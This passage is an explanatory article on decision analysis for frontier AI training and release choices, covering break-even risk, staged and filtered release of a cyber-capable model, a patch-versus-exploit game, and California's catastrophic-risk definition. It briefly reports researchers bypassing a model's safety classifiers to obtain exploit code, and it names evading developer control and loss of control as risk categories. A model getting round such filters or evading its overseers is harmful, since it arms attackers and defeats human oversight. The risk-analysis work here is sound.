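# How to build a decision model for training or releasing a frontier AI model

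## What a decision model of a training or release choice contains

Decision analysis is a method for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. The analyst lists the actions a particular decision-maker could take, the possible results of each, how likely each result is and how good or bad it would be, and then calculates which action does best on average. Engineers, statisticians and economists developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, and companies, hospitals and governments have since used it for decisions about oil wells, surgery and flood defences.

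A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Its developer must decide whether to start a final large training run and whether to release the resulting model. Both choices seem large enough to justify a decision model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls them go/no-go decisions. A company that decides to go ahead accepts some level of risk, even if nobody there has quantified it. In the paper's example, the company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung could find no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

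### The parts, in order

When a company has just finished training an AI model, the company is the decision-maker. A regulator looking at the same AI model would have different powers and answer to different people, so its analysis would differ even if it agreed with the company on every fact.

The option set is the full list of things the company could actually do. It could offer the model through its own servers (a hosted release), which it can later restrict or withdraw, or publish the model's parameters (an open-weight release), which it cannot take back. It could also wait, keep the model in-house, or give it to some users first and to more users later (staged access).

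The model also includes uncertain events, which the company does not control and which affect how well each option turns out. For example, criminals may find a way around the safeguards, or a rival may release something similar next month. Lists of such events tend to be short. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Leaving an event off the list in effect gives it a probability of zero.

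Attributes are the kinds of outcome that count, each measured on a scale such as deaths, dollars of income, or months of lead over a competitor. Values are how much of one attribute the decision-maker would give up to get some of another. Without them, the analyst can't compare an option that saves money with one that saves lives. The probabilities have to be specific to each option. For a release, the relevant one is the conditional catastrophe probability, which is the probability of a defined catastrophe within a stated period given that the company takes a particular option. A general probability of "AI catastrophe" is the same for every option, so it can't help the analyst compare them.

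The discount rate represents time preference by setting how much less weight benefits and harms get for each year they are delayed. At 5% a year, a loss twenty years away counts about 38% as much as the same loss today.

The last part of the model is a decision rule, usually to pick the option with the highest expected utility. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments in biology, defines an action's expected utility as the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's likelihood times its utility. Utility is a number for how good the decision-maker considers an outcome. It need not be proportional to money, but the examples below assume it is, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Other rules exist for people who doubt that they have usable probabilities.

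### A small tree and the break-even probability

Analysts usually draw all this as a tree. In *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a square marks a decision and a circle marks a chance event. The tree for the company's release decision starts on the left with one square, which has two branches, "release" and "withhold". The release branch leads to a circle that splits into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each with its probability. The withhold branch has its own circle, because a catastrophe could still come from somewhere else. Each final branch ends in a value. The analyst works from right to left, averaging the values at each circle, weighted by probability, and choosing the best branch at the square.

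Now suppose that the release would bring benefits worth B, that it would raise the probability of a catastrophe by p, and that the catastrophe would cost L. Relative to withholding, the release has an expected value of B − pL. The two options are equally good when pL = B, so the break-even probability is

p* = B / L

If the assumed benefit of release is $2 billion and the assumed loss from a catastrophe is $10 trillion (for example, a million deaths at $10 million each), the break-even probability of catastrophe, p*, is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The company should release the model if the probability of catastrophe is below p* and withhold it if the probability is above.

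The p in this formula is the amount the release adds to the total probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 3% without the release and 3.01% with it, the number to compare with p* is the difference, 0.0001, not the whole 3.01%, and the release passes. If a catastrophe would also destroy the benefits, the formula becomes B/(B + L), which changes p* by about one part in 5,000.

With a break-even probability, p*, nobody has to estimate p exactly, only whether it is above or below p*. If p* is 0.0002, this helps a good deal when experts' guesses run from one in a million to one in 50,000, because they all fall below it. It hardly helps when the guesses run from one in 100,000 to one in 100, because that range includes p*. The break-even probability also depends on the timing of the harm and the discount rate. If the same catastrophe would happen twenty years in the future and is discounted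 at 5% a year, p* rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0005.

### Why no level of risk is acceptable in itself

p* is not the level of risk that society should tolerate from a frontier model. People choose between options, and a risk is one feature of an option, along with its benefits and drawbacks. They accept the risk only in the sense that they prefer that option as a whole to the others available. For example, a patient might agree to an operation with a 2% chance of death but refuse it if a tablet did the same job, so her consent doesn't show that she finds a 2% risk acceptable in general. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues make this argument in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where they write that there is "no single all-purpose number that expresses 'acceptable risk' for a society". The same five people set out the view at length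 in *Acceptable Risk* (1981).

The same thing happens in the company's tree if we add a third branch, in which the company waits six months and tests the model before releasing it. Waiting costs $0.3 billion of the benefit and halves the added risk. Suppose that immediate release would add a probability of 0.0001, which is half of p*. Immediate release is then worth $2 billion minus $1 billion, or $1 billion, so it beats withholding. But release after testing is worth $1.7 billion minus $0.5 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is better still. Immediate release is now the best option only if the risk it adds is below 0.00006, even though nothing about the model has changed. The new branch also makes some riskier models worth releasing eventually, because delay beats withholding until the untested risk reaches 0.00034, which is well above p*.

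Regulators nevertheless publish fixed risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite a British nuclear standard under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits are probably best understood as decisions made in advance for a whole class of cases. That works tolerably well for aircraft, where the value of a flight-hour varies little and the alternatives seldom change. But there are few frontier models, and their benefits and alternatives differ a lot.

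Setting a risk threshold early still helps guard against motivated reasoning, because a company that works out B after spending a fortune on training is likely to find that B is large. But a threshold also creates an incentive to produce low risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues concede. They recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without settling them, and that companies for now rely mainly on capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures apply. They would weigh harms against benefits when choosing the acceptable level of risk, so Fischhoff's point applies there too. Fischhoff is blunter in a later proposal, also titled *Acceptable Risk*, writing that a logically defensible regulation has to consider all of a technology's consequences, including the good ones.

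This section describes formal analysis but does not endorse it. Fischhoff and colleagues compared it with expert judgment and reliance on historical precedent, and concluded that none of the three is always reliable and that choosing among them is itself political. They also thought that the definition of the problem, meaning which options and consequences are included, often determines the result.

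### A complete precedent: whether to seed a hurricane

"The Decision to Seed Hurricanes" (Howard, Matheson and North, *Science*, 1972; collected in Howard 1983) analyzes whether the US government should drop silver iodide into a severe hurricane that is about to hit the coast. Government scientists had been experimenting with this method, called seeding, to weaken hurricanes' winds. The model has two options, seeding the storm or leaving it alone.

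The main uncertain event was the change in the storm's peak wind before landfall. The analysts gave a probability of 0.49 to the hypothesis that seeding weakens storms (by 15% on average), 0.49 to the hypothesis that it does nothing, and 0.02 to the hypothesis that it makes them stronger. Adding the natural variation of hurricanes produced these inputs:

| Change in peak wind | Probability if seeded | Probability if left alone | Property damage ($ million) | Added cost of responsibility if seeded |
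|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 0.038 | 0.054 | 335.8 | 50% |
| +16% | 0.143 | 0.206 | 191.1 | 30% |
| none | 0.392 | 0.480 | 100.0 | 5% |
| −16% | 0.255 | 0.206 | 46.7 | 0 |
| −34% | 0.172 | 0.054 | 16.3 | 0 |

Multiplying each loss in the table by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $116 million if the storm is not seeded and about $94 million if it is, including $250,000 for the seeding itself.

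However, if a seeded storm grows stronger, the people it hits will hold the government responsible. The analysts therefore added a cost of government responsibility, shown in the last column as a percentage of the damage. This raises the expected loss from seeding to about $111 million and cuts its advantage over not seeding from $22 million to $5 million. On these figures, seeding is the better option only if the probability that it works is above about 0.41.

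Further experiments would have been worth a lot. Knowing beforehand which hypothesis was true would save about $13.6 million on this storm, mostly because the government would leave the storm alone, and avoid the responsibility, if seeding does nothing. Real experiments would save less on this storm because they give imperfect answers, but the knowledge would also be useful for later storms.

The evidence for seeding later proved weak. Experimenters had tried to modify four hurricanes on eight days, and winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days, according to the US weather and ocean agency NOAA. By the mid-1980s, observations of unseeded hurricanes had shown that such storms hold too little supercooled water for seeding to have much chance of working, and that the experimenters had been unable to tell its expected effects from a storm's natural behaviour. If seeding has no effect, seeding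 the 1972 storm would have added about $23 million in government responsibility costs without reducing the damage. The arithmetic was sound, and 0.49 may have been a fair reading of what people knew at the time, but a probability that rests on a handful of trials can still mislead. Klima (2011) later applied decision analysis to a different proposal, using wave-driven pumps to cool the sea in front of storms approaching South Florida.

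### Whose benefit and whose loss

The cost of responsibility is an odd item in the hurricane analysis, because a homeowner who loses a roof suffers the same damage whether or not the wind was natural. An analysis on behalf of the public should arguably leave the cost out if it only reflects officials' fear of blame, but include it if people mind harm caused by their government more than harm caused by the weather. The two readings differ by $17 million for a single storm, and wind measurements cannot settle which is right.

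For a frontier model, the gap between decision-makers is likely to be wider. A company keeps only part of the benefit its model creates, because users get the rest. It also bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, because it cannot lose more than it has. Like the $2 billion and the $10 trillion, the figures below are assumptions, used only to show how far the break-even probability can move.

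| Whose values | Benefit counted | Loss counted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | $0.5 billion | $500 billion | 0.001 |
| One country's government | $0.8 billion | $2 trillion | 0.0004 |
| Everyone now alive | $2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.0002 |
| Everyone now alive and later generations | $2 billion | $1,000 trillion | 0.000002 |

Suppose all four agree that the release would add a probability of 0.0005. The owners expect to gain $0.25 billion, so they release. Everyone now alive, as a group, expects to lose $3 billion. Debating the probability would not resolve this disagreement, because they already agree on it. The last row also overstates the case for caution, because it includes later generations' losses but none of their benefits.

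A developer's private interest can favour either too little risk or too much. A company that captures very little of the benefit and expects most of the blame may hold back a model that the public would be better off having. In the hurricane case, the decision-maker's own exposure similarly weighed against action. When a catastrophe could cause losses greater than the company's worth, private interest favours too much risk. Insurance, liability and regulation can all narrow the gap between private and public interests, and many developers do appear to take the wider public into account. But members of the public cannot choose how much of the risk they bear, and people who would gladly do without the model face the same added risk as its keenest users. That is a reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is too much.

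### Training first, release later

A training decision comes earlier in the decision tree, and the release decision is one of the later nodes that depend on it. This changes the analysis in several ways.

A developer knows less when deciding whether to train a model than when deciding whether to release it. Before a training run, it can measure and forecast the amount of computation, which is a poor guide to risk and useful mainly for flagging models that need a closer look. By the time of release, it can test what the model does. Training also has its own risks, since a model can be stolen or do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. The cost of training counts in full before the run, but by the time of release the money has been spent and should be left out of the calculation, so releasing a model can make sense even if training it did not.

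The value of training a model depends on what the developer will do with it afterwards. Suppose that training costs $1 billion, and that the finished model is equally likely to be one whose release adds a catastrophe probability of 0.0001 or one whose release adds 0.0005. Using the earlier figures for benefit and loss, releasing the safer model is worth $1 billion and releasing the more dangerous one is worth minus $3 billion. Before subtracting the cost of training, a developer that would withhold the dangerous model expects $0.5 billion from the run, and one that would release either model expects minus $1 billion. An analysis of a training run therefore needs a probability that the company will follow its own release rule in a year's time, under pressure from competitors, even though the company will find that number uncomfortable to write down.

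The procedures that would use such an analysis are unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues list the open problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, with separate entries for accepting risk and deciding to deploy. They sort the problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. They offer no solutions because they think the people closest to each problem are better placed to find them.

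The standards that Ziosi and colleagues draw on define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. They give priority to the safety guide, which is reasonable for a paper about preventing harm. But a developer that uses the same definition can complete its risk assessment without listing any benefit of the release, so it has to get B from somewhere else.

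## Listing the options for the release of Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic, a US AI developer, had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. The same skill helps the people who maintain software, because they can repair a flaw once they know where it is. A decision tree with only "release" and "withhold" would have limited Anthropic to arming attackers or leaving the flaws in place, and would have omitted the option it took.

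### What Anthropic did

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

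The best-known result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker Anthropic model, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. PPC Land reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that only a few months before, open-source projects had known AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop" that took maintainers time to check.

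The jump from 22 to 271 probably overstates what this one model contributed. Mozilla's engineers had been working on the problem around the clock since February, and PPC Land attributes much of the drop in false alarms to software that lets a model run code to check whether a suspected bug is real. A release analysis needs the number of flaws Mythos found that Opus 4.6 would have missed with the same tools and hours of work, which can't be calculated from the two totals. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* also quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. So the gain was in speed and quantity, and a patient attacker could in principle have found the same flaws without the model.

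In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Repairs were slower: Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. The customary 90 days for a repair had not yet passed, and Anthropic thought it was missing some of the fixes, but many maintainers were overloaded and a few had asked it to send reports more slowly. The benefit side of the analysis should count repairs that users have installed, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is fixed.

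Access then widened in steps. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it launched a newer model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers detected requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after judging all existing safeguards insufficient. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

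### Seven options

The options below include those Anthropic chose and some it did not. "Defenders" are organisations the developer picks because they look after software many people depend on. "Vetted users" are people who apply and pass a check.

| Option | Who gains access | What the developer can reverse | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Any use, unless someone steals the model or it does damage inside the company | Its own test results, and little about outside use |
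| Defenders first | Selected organisations | Their access, but not their knowledge of unrepaired flaws | How many real flaws the model finds and how fast people repair them |
| Vetted users | Applicants who pass a check | Any user's access, but not what an impostor has already obtained | Which legitimate work needs the capability, and how well the checks work |
| Hosted release with safeguards | Everyone, with filters for harmful requests | Access and filter settings, but not answers already given | How people try to get round the filters, and how often the filters block harmless work |
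| Release with some capabilities withheld | Everyone, outside the blocked subjects | Access, and the list of blocked subjects | The benefits of ordinary use, and little about the blocked subjects |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Nothing | Whatever outside researchers publish, while most use goes unseen |
| Indefinite withholding | Nobody | The decision, but not the lost time | Almost nothing |

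The boundary between safeguards and withheld capabilities is blurry. Ordinary safeguards filter individual requests and let most security work through, while withholding a capability blocks the whole subject, including legitimate work. Fable 5 came close to withholding hacking and biology capabilities. Anthropic set its filters to catch many requests it knew were probably harmless, though it said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The analyst should enter safeguards and withheld capabilities as separate options because narrow filters let more misuse through and broad ones lose more of the benefit.

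Different options also resolve different uncertainties. Anthropic learned a good deal from Glasswing about how slowly people repair software, but much less about how well filters would hold up against criminals, since a bank scanning its own code has no reason to attack the filters. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack them, but a public release brings in many more people with more varied methods. Open-weight release gives researchers the most freedom to study a model, though how much risk it adds depends on which models people can already download.

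Withholding the model indefinitely seems the easiest choice to reverse, because the company can change its mind on any day. But in the meantime the flaws stay unrepaired and other developers keep working. In June Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, the risk from those models could arrive in roughly that time even if the company withholds its own.

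Someone other than the developer may choose from the list. For example, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI had used staged release seven years earlier for GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. In February 2019 it published only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between stages it watched for misuse and shared the larger versions with a few university groups. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

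Two features of OpenAI's GPT-2 release matter for the option set. First, OpenAI staged the release mainly by model size, so everyone got the small version and almost nobody got the large one at first. Second, each stage was an open-weight release, so OpenAI could decline to release the next model but couldn't withdraw one it had already released. OpenAI also had only partial control over the delay. In August 2019, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

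Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2, later wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which ranks the options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Moving toward fully open makes it easier for outsiders to inspect and adapt a model but gives the developer less control over its use. The scale helps developers avoid overlooking an option. It describes how people access a model, but the Mythos decision also depended on who would get access and which subjects the model would help them with. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released on the same day, through the same interface and with the same parameters, but carried very different risks.

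### Recalling a model: the suspension of Fable 5

A developer can reverse a hosted release by suspending access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

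The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do, and the decision model should count the added risk.

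Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the department withdrew its controls, and that the standoff lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, while other Glasswing partners were still waiting. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

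So a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in about a day. If Anthropic had published the parameters on 9 June, the same order would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. But the withdrawal cut off Americans too, although the order was about foreigners, and the defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Nobody could recall the answers the models had given in those three days. An analyst should therefore include the harm a withdrawal does, and should give the hosted-release branch some probability that a government will order a withdrawal the developer would not choose.

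Being able to withdraw a release helps most when harm builds up over time. If misuse does a steady amount of damage each week and the developer notices after two weeks, withdrawing the model then limits the damage to two weeks' worth. But it would come too late to prevent a single disastrous attack in the first week.

### "The Oracle's Gambit": a race to patch or exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker to analyze how long defenders should have a model before everyone else.

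The lab moves first by choosing a window W, the number of rounds in which only the defender has the new model. Each round is a week, and the game lasts 48 rounds. If W is 0, both sides get the new model at the same time. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for the whole game.

In the race that follows, the defender has to detect each software flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the patch repaired, and build an exploit from that. Each side gets one action a week, and its chance of success depends on which model that side has. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each use does one unit of damage to the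 defender, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch.

Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards from the last week, working out each side's best move given what would follow. That gives the defender's expected welfare u(W) for every window. The figure is negative, because it consists of the damage plus a small charge for each action the defender takes. The lab then picks the window with the highest payoff:

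U(W) = u(W) − cW

where c is the cost of one week's delay in public release.

A head start helps because Mythos Preview is more likely than Opus 4.6 to complete each step in a given week. Its weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing the patch, compared with 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29 for Opus 4.6. A step that succeeds with probability k each week takes 1/k weeks on average, and shipping a finished patch takes one week. The average times below for a single flaw are sums of these steps and leave out exploits copied from patches.

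| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving Mythos to both sides makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to about three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit is ready. In the full game, improving the shared model from GPT-4o (2024) to Mythos Preview also helps the defender little. Attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare only moves from −13.79 to −13.22.

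With two flaws, the best early-access window for defenders with Mythos is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units. To test how much the result depends on the exact success rates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four steps from one model to the next. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

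### What the 168 days depend on

Those random draws used a single flaw, and their median window for Mythos was 12 weeks, so adding one flaw doubled the recommended wait. The game can't handle more than about three flaws, because the calculation grows exponentially with their number, whereas the Glasswing partners had more than 10,000 serious flaws to deal with. Anthropic launched Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing, and the game's results aren't a good reason to call that too short. Landolt and colleagues say they have identified a strategy, not a precise duration.

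Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The spread between their estimates was the measure of uncertainty. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so the spread could be narrow even if all five were wrong in the same direction. The 80 to 95% is best read as how robust the choice of early access is to disagreements among the five copies, not as the probability that the choice was right.

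The panel's rates imply that a defender with Mythos needs about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch after finding a flaw. Glasswing provides a rough check on this estimate, since Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for serious flaws that Mythos had found. That average presumably covers only flaws that somebody had already patched, and most of the 530 serious flaws were still open, so the panel could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

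The assumed delay cost of 0.05 means that keeping the new model from the public for a week does a twentieth as much harm as a week of attacks on one wholly unpatched flaw. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for setting this value, so they tried a range and chose one for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. If the delay cost were zero, the lab would have no reason to end the window. If it were above 3.48/24, or about 0.145 a week, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be better. A delay cost of 0.145 isn't outlandish, because delaying a general-purpose model also postpones its use in medicine and programming.

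The game also assumes that the attacker stays on the old model until the lab gives him access to the new one. In practice, a partner's employee could sell access, or a rival could release a similar model. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking access during the window. The chance of at least one leak is then 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that giving more defenders access, as Anthropic did in June, adds a risk of leaks that the game leaves out. If access leaks in week six, the defender has had only a six-week window, but the lab is still paying for a 24-week one.

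Finally, the game leaves out catastrophes, such as an attack that blacks out a region or stops a country's payments. The attacker acts once a week and does at most one unit of damage each time, so total damage stays below 48 units. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a small chance of such an attack accounts for most of the expected loss, the average frequency of attacks is the wrong thing to minimise. Including catastrophes in the game would probably favour longer windows, although it might instead favour reaching more defenders sooner.

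### Adding the missing option

The lab in the game can choose immediate release, a window or an embargo. It cannot give the public the model with its hacking ability blocked while defenders keep the full version, as Anthropic did in June. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards to future work, but their published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

If the attacker never gets the new model's hacking ability, the defender's welfare rises by 3.75 units, from −13.22 under immediate release to −9.47. Blocking this ability also prevents some legitimate uses and causes false alarms. The 48-week comparison below assumes that the resulting loss to the public is 0.01 a week, a fifth of the loss from withholding the whole model.

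| Option | Gain in defender welfare | Cost of delay or blocking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders first for 24 weeks, then everyone | 3.48 | 1.20 | 2.28 |
| Immediate filtered release, filters hold | 3.75 | 0.48 | 3.27 |
| Immediate filtered release, filters fail half the time | 1.88 | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Defenders first for nine weeks, then filtered release | 3.75 | 0.84 | 2.91 |

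The 24-week window ranks first among the game's own options. Filtered release ranks above it if added to the list, provided the filters hold. If the filters might fail at the start and give attackers everything, filtered release still ranks above the window as long as the probability of failure is below about 26%.

The chance of failure was probably higher in April. As late as 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this class. With a 50% chance of failure, immediate filtered release is worth only 1.40, and the best plan in the table is to give defenders nine weeks while engineers improve the filters. That plan assumes that the work succeeds and that the company can wait to confirm this before releasing anything, whereas the lab in the game commits to a date at the start.

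The Amazon report is some evidence about the failure probability, but it is hard to enter in a table where filters either hold or fail. The filters held if Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but they failed within three days if the government was right to treat it as a danger. A better model would allow partial failures and estimate how much of the 3.75 units each one loses.

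## Choosing the outcomes to count, starting from California's definition of catastrophic risk

After listing the options, an analyst has to decide which of their outcomes to count. One starting point is the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Large developers already have to work with this definition, because the act requires them to assess catastrophic risks and publish plans for addressing them.

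### What the law counts

Under AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property

The AI model must also have done at least one of these things in the incident:

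- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

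The causal routes narrow the definition more than the thresholds do. On a plain reading, if a criminal gang used an AI model to find a software flaw and then ran the attack itself, the harm would fall outside the definition even if it reached $10 billion, because people directed the attack. But such attacks were one of the main dangers Anthropic had to weigh when it decided who should get Mythos Preview.

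The casualty threshold is a drafting choice. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, set it at more than 100 people, and the version in a later Assembly analysis set it at more than 50.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds, routes and exclusions as California's law. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the act's original term and definition with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

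The EU's AI Act, quoted in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), sets no such thresholds and defines systemic risk by a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The code, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the act, specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. This list covers the criminal gang, because it includes attacks that people direct with a model's help. But two analysts using it could disagree about whether an event was large enough to count, whereas under California's definition they could mostly settle this by counting casualties and costs.

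### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold suits SB 53's purpose, because a legal duty either applies or it doesn't. It also gives forecasters a fairly clear event to predict. But a developer that simply picks the option with the lowest probability of crossing the threshold is using it as a measure of harm, and it works badly for that.

Suppose that one option has a 10% chance of causing an incident that kills 45 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 60. The first option looks safer because it can't cross the threshold, but its expected deaths are 4.5, compared with 0.6 for the second. The threshold also treats a 0.1% chance of 100 deaths the same as a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths, although the expected deaths are 0.1 in one case and a million in the other. And since the law counts deaths and serious injuries together, 51 broken backs count as much as 51 deaths.

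The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across incidents. If criminals used a model to attack 200 hospitals separately and two patients died in each attack, 400 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. SB 53 also covers some smaller harms under a separate definition, "critical safety incident". For example, a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, normally within 15 days. But developers make these reports after the harm has happened, and a release analysis has to consider such harm beforehand.

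The definition of catastrophic risk naturally leaves out benefits too, although the legislature's findings at the start of the act mention advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and call for balancing benefits against risks. A developer that tried only to minimise this risk would probably never release a powerful model.

### A fuller list, with scales

The list below includes the deaths, injuries and property damage in California's definition, but drops the thresholds. It adds several concerns from the EU code, including critical infrastructure and concentration of power. Each suggested scale measures how much an option would change the outcome compared with withholding the model.

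| Attribute | Scale |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Deaths within five years, counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death |
| Economic loss | Dollars of income and property lost, with no amount added for lives |
| Disruption of critical services | Person-days without power, water, payments or emergency care |
| Lasting loss of human control | Constructed scale from 0 to 4 |
| Concentration of power | Constructed scale from 0 to 4 |
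| Lives saved | Deaths prevented within five years, for example through faster medical research |
| Defensive gains | Serious software flaws that users have patched before anyone exploits them |

Loss of control and concentration of power have no natural unit, so the analyst needs a constructed scale, which is a set of levels described in words. The descriptions should be specific enough that two people reading about the same outcome would assign it the same level. The control column below builds on the EU code, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

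| Level | Loss of human control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People can direct, modify or shut down every copy | Nobody gains power that others can't check |
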